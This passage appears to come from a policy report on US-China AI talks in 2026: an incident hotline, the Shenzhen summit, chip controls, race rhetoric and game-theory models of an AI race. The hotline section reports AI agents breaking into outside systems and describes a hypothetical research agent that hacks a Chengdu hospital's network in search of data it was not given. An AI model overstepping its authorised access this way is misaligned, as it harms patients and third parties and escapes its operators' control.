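Berkowitz notes that some commentators compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone", a hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an American president knew whether he had launched missiles but may not know what a private company's AI agents have done. An AI hotline therefore depends on what each government can find out about AI activity in its own country.

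Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explained to VOA how the two governments could set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Each would also need technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

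The two governments first need to agree on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. After an accident, the country where it began could use the line to warn the other and help stop it. A government would not report an attack it had ordered, but either might use the line to demand an explanation or to warn about a terrorist group.

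The United States does not yet have the first of Triolo's requirements. The laws in California and New York provide only for reports to state authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026, though no federal law specifically required them to. China's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier models only briefly.

### An agent enters a hospital

Suppose an American company is training an agent to do medical research. One night the agent, looking for data it was not given, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies some files and overloads the server that holds patient records. By morning, doctors can't see which drugs their patients are taking, and the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere.

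If AI agents got into sensitive systems in either country, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times. In a hypothetical case, an agent causes a failure at a hospital, and technicians trace the traffic to computers rented from an American cloud provider. They would find the same thing if an American spy agency or a criminal gang had attacked the hospital.

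The company may not know yet. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach, though monitoring training runs as they happen could shorten that delay to hours. The company then has to tell somebody in Washington. If it has no duty to report, its lawyers may advise it to wait until it has established the facts, as OpenAI did before it told Australia.

An official in Washington now has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, and the proposals discussed that autumn would lead to different answers. Triolo thought unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was a likely trigger, so under his rule the official would call as soon as the company reported the break-in. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, so under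 his the official would call about the failed server but not the copied files. The American proposal from before the summit covered threats to national security, and an incident at one hospital in Chengdu might not qualify.

A low threshold would give earlier warning but lead to many more calls. By October, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' unintended actions. If each notice produced a diplomatic message, recipients might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would avoid this but delay warnings until after the damage. One compromise would be for technical staff to exchange routine notices about break-ins and reserve urgent calls for ongoing harm.

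Whoever answers in Beijing must be able to act. The useful questions are whether the agent is still running, whether it has left copies of itself, and which addresses the hospital should block. An embassy's duty officer could only pass these questions on. A warning can also sit unread if no office is expecting it, as OpenAI's email to Australia did. For the gravest cases, such as an agent in a nuclear command system, Sisson thought the message should reach both leaders quickly.

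The Chinese side also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately might call it an accident too. The company's logs could settle the matter by showing the agent's instructions and each step it took. But they might also reveal how the model works, which flaw it used to get in, and which other systems have that flaw. A full reply from Beijing would carry a similar risk, because it would describe a Chinese hospital's weaknesses to a government whose spies might exploit them. The two sides could agree in advance on a short form that gives only the time, the addresses involved, the state of the agent and the fix. That would help the hospital but would do less than the full logs to prove that nobody had planned the attack.

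The channel could even make things worse if American monitoring is poor. Before the channel exists, Chinese officials can infer nothing from Washington's silence. Once Washington has promised to report accidents, they may take silence as a sign that the break-in was deliberate, when in fact the company hasn't noticed it.

Open models create another gap. If the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model and attacked a hospital in Ohio from a server in a third country, Beijing might have no record of the user and no way to stop the agent. Beijing could still share what the developer knows about the model's weaknesses.

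However well designed, a hotline works only if someone is willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel would still have been worth having in Chengdu if it had brought the warning a few hours earlier and given the governments a reason to investigate before they retaliated.

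### New chip restrictions three days before the summit

Bessent set out his expectations for Shenzhen in a speech in New York on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This agenda was much more specific than the September texts. He also told his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

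Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Earlier controls mainly stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but the companies could still train models on them remotely by renting time in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The new rules restricted this remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

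KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in Trump's cabinet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish.

Bessent had negotiated the incident channel, and his department had also helped draft the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He saw no contradiction in this, and rivals can in principle warn each other about accidents while they compete. But the restrictions may discourage honest reports. If a Chinese company had rented forbidden chips abroad and lost control of an AI agent running on them, a full report would reveal that it had evaded American controls. The governments could reduce this problem by promising not to use incident reports to enforce export rules, but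 neither has publicly offered to do so.

### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Their third meeting of the year was friendly, and Xi broke with long-standing practice by greeting Trump at the airport. According to the Chinese readout, they pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug control. Washington had not published its own readout when the talks ended, so the American account comes from interviews and a press conference.

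| Claim about AI | Who made it | Support from the other government |
|---|---|---|
| The countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Trump also spoke of joint safeguards |
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Bessent made a narrower claim about military decisions |
| There should be "minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Trump | a general Chinese pledge to cooperate on AI |
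| Humans must take part in major military decisions | Bessent | Xi's general remark about human control |

The most important claim, about military decisions, depends on Bessent's account. He told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the agreement was among the main achievements of the trip. Rediff (2026) presents his words alongside a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi asks the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi had said much the same about human control in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September without announcing any military commitment. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same promise about nuclear weapons.

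Bessent also described the agreement in three ways, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to approve even a small defensive drone's choice of target, while the last would allow one general to order an operation in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets. To check whether China was keeping the promise, an official would need to know which version it had accepted and what "major" means.

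If the last version is right, the agreement still goes further than Lima, because it extends human involvement from nuclear weapons to other large operations. But it would not stop a hurried officer from starting a war on the advice of faulty software, since the officer's involvement would satisfy it. To prevent this, a rule would have to give officers more time or require a second source of information before they act.

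In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) does not mention AI in describing the declaration, which would have been an obvious place to bring Russia into the Lima commitment.

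### Minimum guardrails

Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's account of the interview, also quotes him as saying "we didn't get into the definition". At the White House the next day, he said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

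Trump did not specify what the guardrails would cover, though they might have included Bessent's point about military decisions, the incident channel or tests before release. The phrase still marks a change in what he was willing to say. In September he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in his CBS interview he had still worried that guardrails might put the United States behind China. Joint guardrails would, at least in theory, address that worry by slowing both countries. KJZZ also mentions pressure at home, where a growing number of technical failures had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director.

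He still described AI as a race, saying at the same press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins." He wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, although he said China would then make its own. Bessent told CNBC that the competition for supremacy in AI would not affect the military agreement. He called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He added that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, concluded that the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

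Xi avoided a public quarrel over the chip rules, saying only that the two sides should constructively manage any disagreement they could not resolve at once. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), criticism of the rules came from a Chinese trade scholar, who wanted Washington to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

### Did the promised dialogue meet?

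Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in or by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, so the governments can say they kept their promise. It is unclear whether officials and technical experts also held a working session in November. In these outlets' reports, neither Bessent in his interview nor Trump at his press conference mentioned one. Nobody has published a list of tested models, a definition of an incident or the name of the office that would answer the line.

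By the standards experts had set beforehand, this result was thin but unsurprising. They had told VOA that the November talks could succeed without a sweeping agreement if the two sides began by exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and their own risk assessments. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this discussion of risk the "low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

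As of early December, the presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to take up AI governance, so any progress would probably come in a separate meeting between the two leaders. Their trade truce will be more urgent, because it expires on 10 January, a week after the new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would push the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips.

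## Whether talk of a race makes agreement harder

The day after discussing AI guardrails with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that whoever wins the technology wins. Several scholars think such talk is itself harmful. They say that if American leaders keep telling the world that China is racing to superintelligence, China may eventually start racing, and an agreement will become harder to reach. Their opponents think the two countries would compete just as hard if nobody used the word "race".

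### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. An actual race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. The story can do harm before a race starts, because people who believe it may act as though the race had already begun. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

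The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because a false rumour that it is failing makes depositors withdraw their money. In the AI version, American officials say that China is racing to superintelligence, so they drop safety rules and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and fund a crash programme, which the Americans then cite as proof that they were right.

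By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the race a fiction. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). For talk of a race to become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as he fears, China must not have been racing at the start, its leaders must take the American talk seriously, and they must change course because of it, with the evidence weaker for each condition than for the one before.

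### Was China racing?

The evidence that China's government was not racing to superintelligence is fairly good. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention superintelligence or AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress", meaning efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

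The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have nonetheless said that they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that they spend far less on it than American companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, for example, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company may spend little because it can't get enough chips or capital, and still be trying to win.

American companies have used talk of a race with China to argue for public money and looser rules. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission for Trump's action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in an argument for looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told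 Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". These examples come from Transformer, which discloses that its main funder also supported research centres that helped to shape Joe Biden's China policy.

The companies are also racing one another, and nobody seriously disputes that. The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), describes two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and says that the race to AGI "that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The US government could slow that race without China's agreement. Talk of China makes this politically harder, and Speaker Mike Johnson has used it to argue against quick regulation. *Mutually Assured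 Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which everyone claims to support responsible AI while delaying or weakening each actual rule.

### Has American talk changed Chinese policy?

The best direct evidence that talk of a race makes agreement harder is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its action plan, whose first line states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is plausible, since anyone proposing limits in Beijing would have to explain why China should accept them while its rival promised to win, but it comes from one person speaking to an American.

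Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that week, and China announced no crash programme in response to the plan. In 2026, while Trump kept talking of a race, the two governments opened a dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel. Such talk evidently doesn't prevent every agreement, though it may help to explain why these were so modest.

American words are also hard to separate from American actions. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a snowball effect in which US technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation and then harsher controls. Rhodium expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If Beijing did start a crash programme, it could be reacting to Trump's speeches or to the loss of advanced chips. Losing the chips would give Chinese planners reason to worry even if American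 officials stopped talking about a race.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They point out that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Such a large public programme would give Beijing a much better reason to race than rhetoric would.

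### How hostility makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used mathematics to show why it matters how rivals feel about each other. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- **Capability, *c*:** how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
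- **Safety, *s*:** how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity, *e*:** how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- **Lead, *Δ*:** the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.

A team with capability *c* and safety level *s* scores *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals.

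Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *Δ* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader therefore has to keep its safety level no higher than *Δ*/*e*. If *Δ*/*e* is above 1, the leader can be completely safe.

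With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with *µ* = 1, averaging over all their possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 |
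|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make matters worse. Five teams that know everything and have maximum enmity cause a disaster 83 percent of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge increased the danger in their model. A team cuts its precautions when it knows a rival is close behind, and has less reason to when it knows nothing. But the knowledge in the model is about how capable a rival is, not how careful, and the teams can't make binding promises, so the result doesn't necessarily count against the inspectors that a US–China agreement would need. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and warn that secrecy can make them harder to reach.

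Race talk probably affects enmity (*e*) in this model, if it has any effect. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean enslavement has an *e* close to 1. It could even be above 1, meaning that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but the paper leaves out that case. Rendall and colleagues quote other researchers' warning that the cold-war slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed much the same preference.

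The formula also shows a weakness in Dario Amodei's plan to widen the American lead with chip controls and use it to work on safety. If the controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but anger Beijing enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4 despite the larger lead. These numbers are invented, nobody knows how to measure a government's enmity, and the model can't show that speeches change it.

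### A game for two governments

A simpler game includes the possibility of an agreement. Two countries each choose restraint or racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below, also invented, show how good each result is for each country, with the first country's number listed first.

| | Second country restrains itself | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| **First country restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
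| **First country races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but holding back is risky. Suppose it is worth 4 to a country if the other also holds back and 0 if the other races, while racing is worth 3 if the other holds back and 2 if both race. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

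Talk of a race can make restraint less likely without changing what either country wants. Suppose leaders in Beijing think there is a 75 percent chance that Washington will hold back. Restraint then has an expected value of 3 to them and racing 2.75, so they hold back. After a few speeches about dominance, they lower their estimate to 60 percent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. Washington, which had been hoping for restraint, sees this and lowers its own estimate of the chance that Beijing will hold back.

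Reassurance can reverse this if both sides believe it. A hotline, shared test results or a laboratory visit might raise *p* above two-thirds, even without a binding commitment.

Reassurance fails if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible *p*. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back would do better by racing. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and friendlier language doesn't help. The countries would need some way to make cheating less rewarding, such as inspectors who find a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. If inspection cut the reward for racing alone back to 3, trust would matter again.

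### Which game are they playing?

The answer depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for "complete world domination". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes it would, and places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. A specialist on Chinese technology, writing for the same institute, doubts that such an advantage exists. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks a nuclear-armed rival could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly.

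*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even a decisive advantage would not justify racing. If superintelligence could give one country military supremacy, its rival might start a war to prevent that. The system might also escape control or undermine democracy at home. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage should therefore accept that these dangers are real, and weigh them before deciding that it is worth racing alone [5].

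Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reach a similar result with a table of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They raise the value of not racing from 3 to 5 after accounting for deterrence and cooperation, and conclude that cooperation is realistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks. Their numbers are also illustrative, and a reader who expects China to cheat would choose different ones. A 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a neutral model in which governments weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

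What leaders say to each other matters in both games. They should reassure each other when the problem is a lack of trust, but when the problem is the prize itself, they need to convince each other that it is smaller or more dangerous than it looks. A warning about loss of control could do this, if the other side didn't take it for a trick.

### Whose survival is at stake?

Race talk often amounts to securitisation, because it presents a rival's lead as a threat to the nation's survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that something people value is in mortal danger and demands exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Leaders can securitise a danger whether or not it is real, and some real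 dangers are never securitised.

American politicians who warn of Chinese dominance want to protect the nation, while scientists who warn of extinction want to protect humanity. Buzan and Wæver used the word "macrosecuritisation" for security claims made on behalf of something larger than one state.

In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why claims that something endangers everyone so often fail. He argues that the great powers decide whether such claims succeed. When their leaders see a technology mainly as a source of national strength or as a threat from a rival, they do not treat it as a danger to everyone, even if they admit that it is one.

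The classic example is the failed attempt to control the atomic bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear materials, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side could argue that the other's order put it in danger, and the plan failed. AI could lead to a similar dispute, in which China demands an end to chip controls before it limits its laboratories and the United States demands the limits first.

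Sears's account fits much of what officials have said since 2023. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, took the danger seriously and described it as a weapon in hostile hands. Trump treats a slowdown as an advantage for China. But the theory explains failures to agree better than partial successes. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should control nuclear decisions, even though both governments regarded AI as a matter of national security. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, which may be why they could agree.

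### Experiments on the public

Critics often say that talk of an AI race crowds out concern about safety. Critics of extinction warnings have similarly said that these warnings distract people from present harms such as bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this second claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

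Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every case. People may also be able to worry about losing to China and losing control of AI at the same time, though Hoes and Gilardi did not test that pair.

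An older experiment comes closer to answering the question. It was part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told every participant in the experiment that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an article urging America to stay ahead, another read one about the dangers of an arms race, a third read one that appealed to common humanity, and a control group read no article. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and cooperating with China, even if this lost America some of its advantage.

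On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, cooperation and investment, and support for one barely predicted support for the other. Those who read about the dangers of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, so warning people about the race may help the case for an agreement. But because even the control group had heard about an arms race with China, the experiment can't show what happens when a politician first brings China up. A cleaner test would be to tell only one of two groups that China might pull ahead, then ask both about the same safety law or treaty.

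Online samples are also weak evidence about leaders. Participants read a headline once, answer a few questions and face no consequences, whereas a president hears the same argument for years from advisers, donors and generals, has secret intelligence about what China is building, and knows that Chinese officials are listening to the reply. Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways, so results from the public are still some evidence about leaders. None of this evidence covers Chinese officials, whose beliefs matter as much as those of American leaders but whom hardly anyone can survey.

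### The case that the race is real

The opposing argument is that the two governments would compete even without talk of a race. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, and American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. Xi seldom describes AI as a race, yet he has told the Politburo to concentrate the country's efforts on advanced chips. A government can compete hard while describing its goal as self-reliance. If both governments would compete anyway, telling American politicians to choose other words would only make them less candid.

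This is persuasive about competition in general, but Ó hÉigeartaigh denies the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. Two countries can compete for customers, chips and military uses without either betting everything on one system. The distinction matters for an agreement because a country that wants to sell AI tools to hospitals and factories gives up little by accepting limits on superintelligence.

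Confidence about winning may even make talks easier. Before the Shenzhen summit, Chan told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. A president who thought he was losing would find talks much harder to justify. Chan did not expect the talks to lead far, and he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

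Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept limits that might keep it in second place. McGuire still thought that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

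Both men can be right, because each leader acts on his own estimate. Trump says China is a year behind, and that makes him comfortable enough to talk. If Xi thinks the gap is closing, he can also talk, but he will avoid promises that would stop Chinese companies from closing it. The likely outcome is a friendly meeting with few commitments, which is roughly what happened in Shenzhen.

Chan's point also suggests that leaders may gain room to negotiate by saying their country is winning the race, but lose it by saying their country is about to fall behind. Trump makes both claims, often on the same day.

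### Rivals who signed treaties

American and Soviet leaders competed and made agreements at the same time. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" that he said favoured the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but his administration expanded its missile force anyway. This is probably the best historical example of what Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, a false story about a race that encouraged a weapons buildup. Yet in August 1963 Kennedy's government signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

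The test ban worked partly because each country could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because they were harder to tell apart from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. In May 1972, Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used, and less than three weeks later he was in Moscow signing limits on nuclear missiles. Hostile words and even hostile acts did not stop an agreement that both sides could check. That year the Soviet Union also signed the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly expanded its programme.

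This suggests that better verification would help an AI agreement more than politer rhetoric would. But Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

During the cold war, the United States also helped the Soviet Union without a treaty. As Rendall and colleagues recall, it shared information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They want governments to share methods of controlling AI in a similar way, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a system. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system reliably obedient could also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet missile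 more powerful. Tests that only detect dangerous behaviour might be easier to share.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a test ban eighteen years after the first atomic bombs, and shortly before signing it they came close to war over Cuba. If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away, governments may have much less time to reach an agreement on AI.
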